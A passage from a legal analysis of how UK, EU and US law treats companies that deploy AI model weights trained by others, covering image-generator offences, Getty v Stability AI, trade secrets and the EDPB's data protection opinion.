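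General-purpose models almost certainly fall outside section 72, even if they are easy to misuse. Section 111, on testing, refers separately to investigating whether a technology "may have been made or adapted for use" in creating illegal material and testing whether it "may be used" to create it. The second phrase would be redundant if the first covered everything capable of producing such material. Both sides in Parliament also read the offence this way. In the House of Lords debate of 2 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said it covered models "designed specifically" to generate abuse material. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed a broader version, complained that it caught only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for that purpose.

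The Act does not contain the words "specifically" or "exclusively", or any equivalent of the factsheet's assurance that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Suppose a fine-tuner removes the safety training from a general-purpose model, trains it on pornography and advertises that it has no limits, knowing that some buyers will make abuse images. The fine-tuner's main purpose is to sell a pornography generator. The courts would have to decide whether the fine-tuner has also adapted the model for use in "facilitating" abuse images.

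The history of the weights matters again once they change hands. The test in section 46A is whether the thing "is made or adapted" for the prohibited use, and the section does not specify by whom. If the uploader adapted the model for abuse images, the firm's later training on product listings does not obviously undo that. Merged models are harder still. Somebody who wants only a better portrait generator might average the weights of one such model with those of three ordinary ones. The Act does not specify whether that person's purpose or the source model's history counts. A company further down the chain may never learn of the merger, so in practice it would have to rely on having had no cause to suspect.

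### Nudification tools and reasonable steps

Section 99 depends much less on the defendant's state of mind. The Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", which are fake nude or sexual pictures of adults. The words "for use" appear again, but here Parliament defined them. A person acts for that use if a reasonable observer, taking everything into account, would conclude that they did.

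This definition is also evidence of what section 72 means. When Parliament wanted a thing's purpose to be judged from an outsider's view, it said so in the statute. Section 72 has no such clause, which supports reading its "for use" as referring to the maker's own purpose.

Under section 99, a company cannot rely on its good intentions. Relevant circumstances would presumably include the product's name, its advertising, the example pictures and whether there are any filters. A service that only produces pictures of kettles is not at risk of liability. But suppose the thirty-person firm adds a virtual fitting room for lingerie shops. A customer uploads a photograph, and the model redraws the person in the shop's underwear. Older law on intimate images covers some pictures of people in underwear, so a reasonable person might well say that the firm supplies a generator, even if the firm thinks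 of itself as selling clothes.

The firm would then need the defence in section 99, which requires it to prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on someone without that person's consent. Such steps could include requiring proof that the customer is the person in the photograph, blocking nudity in the output and closing accounts that upload pictures of many different people. Because the firm must have taken "all" reasonable steps, the defence fails if the prosecutor identifies one that it omitted. Not knowing what the weights could do would not help the firm, since a firm that never considered the question will probably have taken no steps.

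For companies with inherited weights, this rule is in one respect fairer than it looks, because the steps concern users and outputs, which a deployer controls regardless of who trained the model. The company can also test its filters on pictures of consenting adults. It could not run a comparable test with child abuse images, because making the test picture is itself a crime.

Section 99 does not prohibit possession, although the law firm Osborne Clarke lists it among the prohibited acts for both kinds of generator in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The Lords had proposed a possession offence for nudification tools, but the government rejected it. The minister Sarah Jones told the House of Commons on 14 April 2026 that the other measures together would already "deliver an effective ban on nudification tools", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill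 Debate* (2026). A company that discovers it has downloaded nudifying weights does not commit this offence by keeping them on its servers, but would commit it by offering them to customers.

### Hosts: liability only after knowledge

Operators of a model platform are far less exposed to liability than people who download from it. Under both offences, an internet service provider is not liable for storing a generator that a user uploaded if the provider did not know what it was at the time of upload and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. Cause to suspect alone does not make the provider liable. Earlier drafts used the phrase "actual knowledge", which the government shortened to forms of "know" in what it called a minor drafting change.

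Suppose a stranger comments on the page for the uploader's model that it makes abuse images, and nobody at Hugging Face has read the comment. The platform is protected, but a firm that downloads the model from that page is at serious risk of liability, because the comment may give it cause to suspect. The difference is defensible, since a platform of that size cannot read every comment, while the firm chose one model and could have read the whole page. But the host's protection also means that an informal complaint has little effect until someone with responsibility sees it.

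The Act defines an internet service provider as anyone who provides a service over the internet, which includes the thirty-person firm. But the exemption covers information "provided by a user" of the service, so it does not protect the firm for its own model, because the uploader was never the firm's customer. It would protect the firm if the firm let shops upload their own fine-tuned models and one of them turned out to be a generator.

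The exemption also covers only storage. Many platforms run models to generate pictures at visitors' request. Because a "thing" can be a service, such a platform may be supplying a generator, and would then have to satisfy the stricter tests. Volunteers who compress popular models and publish the smaller copies are suppliers rather than hosts, and a prosecutor might argue that they also adapt the models.

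### Authorised testing

Testing whether an image model can produce child abuse images can mean creating one, which UK law already punishes whether or not the image shows a real child. Hanson (2025) wrote to the opposition, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing models for this ability. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

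Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating defences for authorised testers. According to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers may include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse imagery online. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions.

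The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Ministers do not appear to have made any yet, so nobody appears to have the defence for now. Section 72 will also have an exception for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, which might protect a company that keeps a suspicious model while contacting the police. That exception covers having the generator but not the pictures a test produces.

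The list of offences that the regulations can cover includes section 72 but not section 99. The omission matters little to someone who only prompts a nudification tool, because using one for a test is neither making nor supplying it. It matters more to a researcher who fine-tunes a model to measure how easily it becomes a nudifier, because that researcher adapts a model for the prohibited use and would need either the exception for preventing crime or to prove that they took all reasonable steps.

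The lack of a lawful test also affects the meaning of "cause to suspect". A court could hardly fault the thirty-person firm for failing to run a test that was itself criminal. Once authorisations exist, that excuse becomes weaker for large developers, but ministers probably would not authorise every small company that deploys an image model. A positive result might be cause to suspect that somebody had adapted the weights for abuse images, but it would not prove it, since a general-purpose model can produce them too.

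### The duty to check that Parliament rejected

Kidron objected that the testing defence was "permission, not obligation". Her amendment would have required every provider of an online service, expressly including large language models, to assess how likely people were to use the service to create child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or to the National Crime Agency, and 14 days to agree on countermeasures. Providers outside Ofcom's remit would have faced penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

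The amendment would have created a true duty to inquire, which would have applied to the thirty-person firm even without a warning sign and regardless of who trained the weights. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, added that such a duty would greatly help parents who sued a provider for damages, since they could show that the provider had neglected a legal obligation. The government replied that the amendment duplicated existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. Lord Davies, for the opposition, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and how companies of very different sizes could apply it consistently. Nearly any capable image model carries some risk of this kind, so the authorities might have received a report from almost every provider. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

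Parliament also considered making chatbot providers criminally liable for what their products write. One clause, debated in the Lords on 18 March and reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot "which produces content" promoting terrorism or threatening national security. The clause did not mention knowledge, so a deployer could have been guilty over a response it could not have predicted. On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on a group of amendments that included a chatbot offence, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows. Wiggin and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both wrongly tell clients that the Act contains such an offence.

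Section 248 of the Act lets the Secretary of State extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online platforms, to AI services. A chatbot currently falls outside the 2023 Act if it doesn't connect users with each other, search several websites or generate pornography. Part of the difficulty is the mental element. Baroness Doocey told the Lords that the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation thinks chatbots do not trigger the duties on illegal content, because software does not show intent (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Regulations under section 248 could remove that obstacle and require providers to assess their services for illegal content. That would bring back much of the duty to check, under Ofcom's supervision. The Secretary of State must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations come first.

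## Getty Images v Stability AI: "reason to believe" that weights are an infringing copy

Copyright law, unlike the UK offences on image generators, is concerned mainly with what a model learned from rather than what it is for. Getty Images, an American company that licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 for training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. By the end of the trial in 2025, its copyright claim had narrowed to whether the model's weights were an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. If they are, a company that downloads them in the UK for its business can be liable, provided it had reason to believe they were infringing.

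### Copying a work and dealing in copies

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 distinguishes primary from secondary infringement. Copying a photograph without permission is primary infringement, and so is storing it electronically, even for a moment. The copier's state of mind is irrelevant, except that a claimant cannot recover damages from someone who had no reason to believe the work was in copyright. If one of the thirty-person firm's clients had taken a product picture from a rival's catalogue, the firm would have infringed by copying that picture when it loaded the 20,000 listings onto its server for fine-tuning, even though it could not have known where the picture came from.

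Secondary infringement is aimed at people who handle copies that others have made, such as importers of pirated books. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Act, it covers importing an "article" into the UK other than for private use, possessing it in the course of a business, and selling or distributing it. The article must be an infringing copy, and the person must know this or have "reason to believe" it.

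Companies that inherit weights mainly risk liability for secondary infringement, because they did not copy the training images themselves. The upstream developer did, usually on servers abroad, where the 1988 Act does not apply. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty abandoned its claim over the training because there was no evidence that any of it took place in the UK. Getty also dropped a claim over the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The law firm Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* points out that most generative models reach the UK only once they are finished, which makes the rule on secondary infringement important well beyond this case.

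The usual authority on "reason to believe" is *LA Gear v Hi-Tec Sports* (1992), a case about imported shoes. A person has reason to believe something if they know facts from which a reasonable person would conclude that it is true. Facts that would only make a reasonable person suspicious are not enough, and the importer gets a reasonable time to evaluate them. This test is more lenient than section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act, under which cause to suspect defeats the defence. It also differs from ordinary constructive knowledge, because the importer must actually know the underlying facts. So a warning on a download page might not count if nobody at the firm had read it.

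### Why the weights were an article but not a copy

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that only a physical object can be an "article". The Act defines copying to include storage "in any medium by electronic means", and she thought those words broad enough to cover cloud storage, even though nobody had it in mind in 1988. Otherwise authors would lose protection for electronic copies traded electronically.

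But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion was not one. She relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held data from a Sony game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one of Getty's photographs, even briefly. The photographs were on the servers used for training, and the weights changed in response to them.

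An expert witness, Professor Brox, supported this by comparing file sizes. LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, whereas the weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. That is about 0.6 bytes for each of the 5.85 billion pictures, less than it takes to store one letter.

The comparison shows that the weights cannot contain all the pictures, but they could contain a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images, probably because those images occur many times in the data. Getty did not allege that the model had done this with any of Getty's images. Another claimant who can get their own picture out of the weights could therefore bring a different case.

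Getty's argument starts from section 27, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed the copyright. The section does not expressly require the article to contain a copy. Training involved storing the photographs and repeatedly exposing the weights to them, so Getty argued that Stability would have infringed by making the model in the UK. Getty added that developers could otherwise do their copying abroad and import the resulting models. The judge replied that "making" an intangible article means producing the final file rather than working out its contents, and that the final file does not copy any photograph.

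Getty has a good argument on the Act's wording, but it is hard to see what would limit its reading. Suppose a furniture maker abroad designs a chair with pirated software. The maker copies the software while making the chair, yet nobody would call the imported chair an infringing copy of the software. Getty can answer that its photographs shaped the weights, while the software's code left no trace in the chair. That distinction is sensible, but it does not appear in the Act.

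### The appeal

On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she said that no court had considered the issue before and that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, estimate that judgments follow within one or two months of a hearing.

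Stability may also have asked the court to reconsider whether an intangible file can be an article. If it cannot, Getty loses regardless of what "infringing copy" means, and downloading weights falls outside secondary infringement. If the court instead accepts Getty's reading, it must still decide whether training the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, as Slaughter and May note. The answer could vary between models, because British law lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research. Weights from a university might therefore not be infringing copies, even if a company's would be.

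### What a deployer would have reason to believe if Getty won

The judge also made findings about what Stability had known, in case a higher court disagreed with her. The evidence included model cards and internal messages. In a June 2022 chat, staff discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset" and expected people to complain that the model had learned from their copyrighted work. The judge listed four facts that Stability knew or had reason to believe, but a deployer would not necessarily know the same facts.

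| Fact about the model | A company using Stable Diffusion 2 | The thirty-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright protects pictures of this kind | Knows | Knows |
| The developer trained it on LAION datasets, drawn from a crawl of the web | Can read this on the model card | Has only the name of the original model and the words "curated data" |
| The owners of the pictures had not consented | Could hardly think otherwise | May know this of the original model, but not of the added data |
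| The data included pictures with Getty's watermark | Knows if it has seen the watermark in the output or read the judgment | Knows only if a watermark turns up |

After the trial, the parties agreed a summary recording that Stability would admit knowledge if Getty's reading of the law was right, so its knowledge was hardly in dispute. Still, the judge's approach suggests that only knowledge of the facts counts. On Getty's reading, Stability would have had reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy, even though the legal question was open enough for the judge to decide it in Stability's favour. A deployer could not expect to escape liability by relying on legal advice that weights are not copies. An American ruling that the training was fair use would not help either, since section 27 applies British law to the training as if it had happened in the UK.

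If Getty wins, a company that still runs Stable Diffusion 2 from its own computers in the UK would almost at once have "reason to believe" that the weights are an infringing copy, because the relevant facts are in a public judgment. The judge found that people in the UK had downloaded the versions at issue many times, perhaps millions, and a download for business is an import.

The thirty-person firm would be safer because it knows less. It may know that developers often train on scraped pictures, but the Act requires reason to believe that the weights are an infringing copy of the claimant's own work. The firm could infer that fairly easily if the claimant has a collection as large as Getty's. If the claimant is a photographer with a few hundred pictures online, the firm has something closer to a suspicion. Users of well-documented models would therefore face the most risk under Getty's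 reading, which would give developers, who already disclose less than they used to, another reason to disclose nothing.

The firm's advantage would last until a rightsholder wrote to it. Getty's letter to Stability in January 2023 alleged that some 12 million links to its content had gone into training. A letter that identified particular pictures and showed that they were in the training data would give the firm reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy, once it had time to check, but a bare accusation probably would not.

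The firm could avoid the problem by never bringing the weights into the country. Getty accepted that customers of DreamStudio, Stability's web service, import nothing, because the model stays on servers abroad. Popple and Acton see this as a possible workaround for Stability, and a deployer could use it too. The copyright law of the country where the servers are located would then apply.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning would produce a new article whose making involved no infringement. The firm made its final weights in the UK from its clients' listings. If "making" covers only that last step, Getty's pictures were not used in it. But Getty's reading depends on a broad view of making, and Popple and Acton warn that it could cover any article that benefited from an infringing work "anywhere in the process". Even on the narrower view, the unmodified file that the firm downloaded would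 remain an infringing copy, and the firm presumably still has it.

### Memorised lyrics: GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court held that a language model did contain copies. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned that for ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics so readily, they must be fixed in the model's weights, even if only as numbers spread across the model. It found that these were reproductions under copyright law, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. The exception permits copying to analyse data, and keeping whole lyrics goes beyond analysis.

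Popple and Acton call the two cases "quite different", since Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty's concession at trial makes it unlikely that the Court of Appeal will consider whether Stable Diffusion contained copies, although Mills & Reeve, another law firm, expected it to. The Munich judgment was not final, and OpenAI said it disagreed with it, so a higher German court could still take a different view. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

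For a company with inherited weights, the Munich reasoning is harsher than Getty's. If the weights contain a song's lyrics, then downloading the weights, quantizing them, or loading them onto another server copies the lyrics. In the UK that would be primary infringement, and the company could no longer defend itself on the ground that it had no reason to believe the weights were an infringing copy. In Germany, a rightsholder can get an injunction without showing fault, although damages require intent or negligence. The company could prompt its model for famous songs and block any lyrics it reproduces, but no number of prompts would establish that the weights contain no protected text. The same difficulty arises with personal data.

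### Cox v. Sony: knowledge is not enough in the United States

American law also imposes liability for direct copying without proof of intent, as Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) explains. For decades, lower courts held companies liable for contributory infringement if they knew their customers were infringing and continued to help them. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that approach on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

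Cox, a broadband provider, had received more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously reversed. Writing for seven of them, Justice Thomas held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A claimant can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or supplied a service "tailored" to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

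Suppose some of the firm's customers keep generating mugs with a famous cartoon character on them, and the studio complains. After *Cox*, the firm does not become a contributory infringer merely by reading the complaint and continuing to serve those customers. Proving wilful blindness would not help the studio either, because it is only a substitute for knowledge, and knowledge is no longer enough. The position would be different if the firm had fine-tuned the model on the studio's films and advertised the resemblance.

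Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* expects the decision to matter for generative AI services. But the comparison with broadband is imperfect, because Cox transmitted files that its subscribers had chosen, whereas the AI firm's own model draws the picture. The studio would argue that the firm itself did the copying. If a court agreed, the firm would be liable even if it had never heard of the character, and its ignorance would affect only the damages. Statutory damages normally start at $750 for each work, and a court can reduce them to $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe that it was infringing. The studio could also allege vicarious liability, which likewise requires no knowledge, if the firm profits directly from the infringement and could have stopped it.

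### Stolen weights

Copyright probably does not protect the weights themselves, since no human author chose the numbers. A developer whose unpublished weights have leaked would more likely turn to trade secret law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal statute of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The thief is liable, and so is anyone who later acquires or uses the secret if they know or have "reason to know" that somebody obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy.

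According to the *Restatement of Torts* (1939), an influential summary of American law, a person should know such a fact if a reasonable person would infer it from what they already know, or if a reasonable person would make inquiries and a diligent inquiry would reveal it. Even if the firm had been wrong not to question the anonymous uploader, its failure to ask would not give it reason to know if the uploader would have lied and no other source was available.

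A leak in January 2024 shows how quickly a company's knowledge of a model's origin can change. An anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Until then, a company using miqu had only rumours and an anonymous source to go on, though these should have made it ask questions if it was careful. Once Mensch had confirmed the leak, the company had reason to know about it. By that time others had begun merging miqu with other models, and someone who later downloaded a merged model under a different name might never have heard of the leak.

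Because the test applies at the time of each use, a company can start out innocent and become liable when the owner writes to it. If it has already built a business on the weights, an American court may in exceptional circumstances order it to pay a royalty rather than stop using them.

The owner also has to act quickly, because information stops being secret once everybody has it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an injunction against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had probably already spread too widely to be a secret. A company that downloads leaked weights a year after thousands of others therefore has a good defence even if it knows where they came from, but a company that gets them privately from a rival's former employee does not.

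### Weights trained on another company's outputs

A developer can also imitate a competitor's model without stealing its weights, by collecting millions of its answers and training on them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this. Trade secret law fits such a case poorly, because the competitor gives its answers to any paying customer, so the individual answers are not secret, and the federal statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means". Terms of service often prohibit training on outputs, but they bind only those who agreed to them, and a company that later downloads the imitating model's weights usually has not.

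The competitor's best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a public website that gave life-insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of them might still be improper. A developer that opened thousands of accounts under false names to harvest answers would be in a worse position, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

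A deployer of the resulting weights would be liable only if it had reason to know that the answers had revealed a trade secret and that the developer had obtained them improperly. A press accusation that the developer denies hardly establishes either. Tests of a model's ancestry might strengthen the suspicion, but similar answers do not show how the developer obtained its data.

The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive goes further by covering "infringing goods", which benefit significantly from a trade secret that was unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A company that sells them is liable if it knew or ought to have known about the unlawful use. Getty wants copyright law to treat imported models in much the same way, as unlawful because of how they were made, whatever they contain. It is unsettled whether downloaded weights count as "goods". If they do, a deployer in Europe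 could be liable for selling a model that contains none of the trade secret holder's files, once it ought to have known how the developer trained it.

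## The European data protection opinion: a deployer's duty to assess how a model was trained

Under the copyright and trade secret rules, a company rarely has to investigate a model until something gives it reason to. But if the weights hold personal data, European data protection regulators expect the company, before deploying them, to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. Most duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Developers who scrape the web can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". This allows a company to use data it needs for a lawful purpose,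 unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own (the "balancing test"). The controller must also be able to show that it complies, so a company without records can be in breach even if it did nothing else wrong.

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the big American technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, what happens to a model if its developer broke these rules. The Board answered in section 3.4 of its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National regulators must take "utmost account" of the opinion, and Jambert and De Cicco (2025) point out in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that the Board may be able to follow it up with a binding decision. The opinion is not legislation, however, and a court could disagree with it.

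### Three scenarios

The EDPB considers three scenarios, and in each the developer had no valid legal ground for using personal data in training.

If the same company trains a model unlawfully and then deploys it, regulators decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, for example because people would not expect anyone to go on using their data. If a regulator orders the company to delete the data, it can't keep using that data inside the model.

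If a different company deploys the model, regulators consider what that company did to find out about the training.

If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone deployed it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect the deployment. Regulators can still act against the developer over the training. The GDPR still covers any personal data customers type into the product.

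The thirty-person firm could be in two of these positions at once. Someone else trained the weights it downloaded, so for that training it is only the deployer. But if its 20,000 product listings include photographs of people modelling clothes, and it had no legal ground for training on them, it is both developer and deployer for those photographs.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the relations between them, so unlawful training would not make later use unlawful. The EDPB declined to adopt this as a general rule. It held that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original, and still be recoverable.

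A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining data about any person in the training set is "insignificant", whether someone extracts the data directly from the weights or gets it by prompting the model, even by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The test is easier to meet for a model that only a company's own staff can reach, and hardest for one with open weights, because strangers can attack it with any method they like.

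The developer holds most of the evidence that regulators look for. This includes the addresses of the data sources, the filters applied before training, and any use of techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can influence the weights. The firm could run attacks on the model itself, but passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. If the firm claims that the model is anonymous and cannot document the claim, a regulator may find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

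The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) may soften this slightly. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes their approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means of identification each is reasonably likely to use. A deployer could then argue that it has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The argument is weaker for a company that holds the complete weights, because it can run every published extraction attack.

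### What counts as an appropriate assessment

When one company deploys a model that another trained, the EDPB tells regulators to consider whether the deployer made "an appropriate assessment" to confirm that the developer had not used personal data unlawfully (paragraph 129). It mentions checking where the data came from (for instance, a data breach) and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

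Under paragraph 130, the depth of the assessment depends on risk, in particular the risk that the deployment poses to the people whose data was used to train the model, who may not be the product's users. A service that answers questions about named individuals calls for a more thorough assessment than one that describes household appliances, even if both run on the same weights.

The EDPB opinion gives deployers a duty to inquire. A vague model card is a reason to ask questions, and a firm that never asked has fallen short even if there was no warning to find. Regulators consider this failure when they judge whether the deployment is lawful, but it is not automatically a breach. By contrast, a vague model card does a firm little harm under the UK's "cause to suspect" test.

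An official finding of infringement works more like constructive knowledge. The EDPB gives such a finding particular weight because the deployer then "could not ignore that the initial processing was unlawful", and a company could hardly answer that it never looked. What the authority found also matters. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. That order concerned the chatbot service, so it does not establish that DeepSeek trained its open weights unlawfully, but a deployer of those weights would be wise to read it.

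The opinion is least clear about a deployer that investigates properly but doesn't discover that the model was trained unlawfully. Under paragraph 132, regulators assessing the deployer's own balancing test should consider the unlawful training, its severity and any safeguards, such as filters that the deployer cannot circumvent. The paragraph does not limit this to unlawfulness that the deployer could have discovered. A careful deployer with a low-risk product should usually do well in the balancing test, but the EDPB doesn't guarantee this.

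### What the firm could check

Suppose the firm is established in the EU. In a day or two it could read what the original developer has published about its training data, search for decisions against that developer, and check whether any dataset it names came from a breach. It could write to the uploader. It could also prompt the model with the names of private individuals, block any personal details it reveals, and keep dated records of all this. For a service that writes product descriptions, these steps might well be enough as far as the original model is concerned.

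The firm could find out almost nothing about the "additional training on curated data". It cannot search for decisions against the uploader because their legal name is unknown. It also cannot find out whether the images came from a shop's catalogue or somebody's hacked phone.

Knowing the source of the training data would not show whether it was collected lawfully, because two developers can scrape the same website and only one of them comply with the law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, lists measures that affect whether scraping is lawful, such as defining precisely what to collect, filtering out certain categories of data and avoiding websites that clearly object to scraping. A deployer could turn this list into questions for its supplier. But the guidelines cover organisations that scrape data or hire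 someone to do it, and leave open how much a company that only acquires the weights must establish about how the data was collected.

A supplier's declaration helps only a little. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB considers that such a declaration "may not constitute a conclusive finding of compliance", though regulators may take it into account. The firm's service is almost certainly not high-risk, so nobody has to give it such a declaration. An informal assurance from an anonymous account would carry even less weight. A known supplier might agree to cover the firm's losses, which would help with the cost of replacing the model but would not make using it lawful.

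One objection is that deployers cannot make the assessment without the upstream developer's records. Whether a developer had a legitimate interest depends on its filters, its balancing test and how it handled data subjects' objections, all of which are usually private. On this view, the deployer would write a memo recording that it searched and found nothing, and the people in the training data would be no better protected.

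Regulators could reply that a deployer chooses its model, and that missing records are a reason to choose another. That is a fair answer to the firm, which picked a stranger's modification when it could have used the original. It is less convincing for deployers in general, since the developers of even the best-known open models disclose little about their data. Still, the duty gives developers who want customers in Europe some reason to publish more, because a lack of documentation counts against the deployer under the opinion. The rule on infringing copies that Getty wants lacks this advantage, since it would make a deployer safer with an undocumented model.

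### Orders to delete a model

Under paragraph 114, a regulator that finds training was unlawful can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used data. If erasing only part of the dataset is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The regulator must consider whether this is proportionate, given the risks to individuals, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data and what is technically and financially feasible. Retraining the model without the data may be enough.

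Individuals can also demand erasure of data that a company processed unlawfully. Velli (2025), in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, notes that erasure may be technically complex for AI models. The weights have no separate entry for each person that a company could delete. A developer with the training data can retrain the model without that person's data. The firm doesn't have the training data, so it would have to filter the model's output or stop using it.

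The remedies also differ in what the company must have known. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. This includes a breach where the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct was infringing. In a claim for compensation, the law presumes fault unless the controller proves that it was not in any way responsible. An order to stop using data or erase it requires no fault, so a company that assessed a model well could avoid a fine but still lose the use of the model.

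American regulators have gone further in practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies destroy models built on data they had obtained unlawfully. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' pictures, after the FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition. In 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without parental consent. Both cases were settled, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could have forced the companies to delete their models.

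The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a deployer's situation. Rite Aid bought its face-recognition system from outside vendors, and the FTC faulted it for using the system on shoppers without testing or asking about its accuracy. The FTC's objection concerned how well the system worked, not how the vendors had trained it. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same.

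Orders of this kind work well for a model kept on one company's servers but badly for open weights. An FTC order generally binds the company it names and those acting together with it, so a stranger who downloaded the weights earlier would not have to delete them. In Europe, a controller that erases data must notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB thinks this could require a developer to notify deployers, but a developer who published weights for anonymous download does not know who the deployers are.

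If the weights contain personal data, the firm processes that data whenever it stores or runs them, and a European regulator can also order the firm itself to stop. The EDPB notes that Italian law is stricter because it forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change what a deployer has to look for. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states explicitly opposed the new article. In September they were still offering only a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected that a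 recital would not give businesses the certainty they need.

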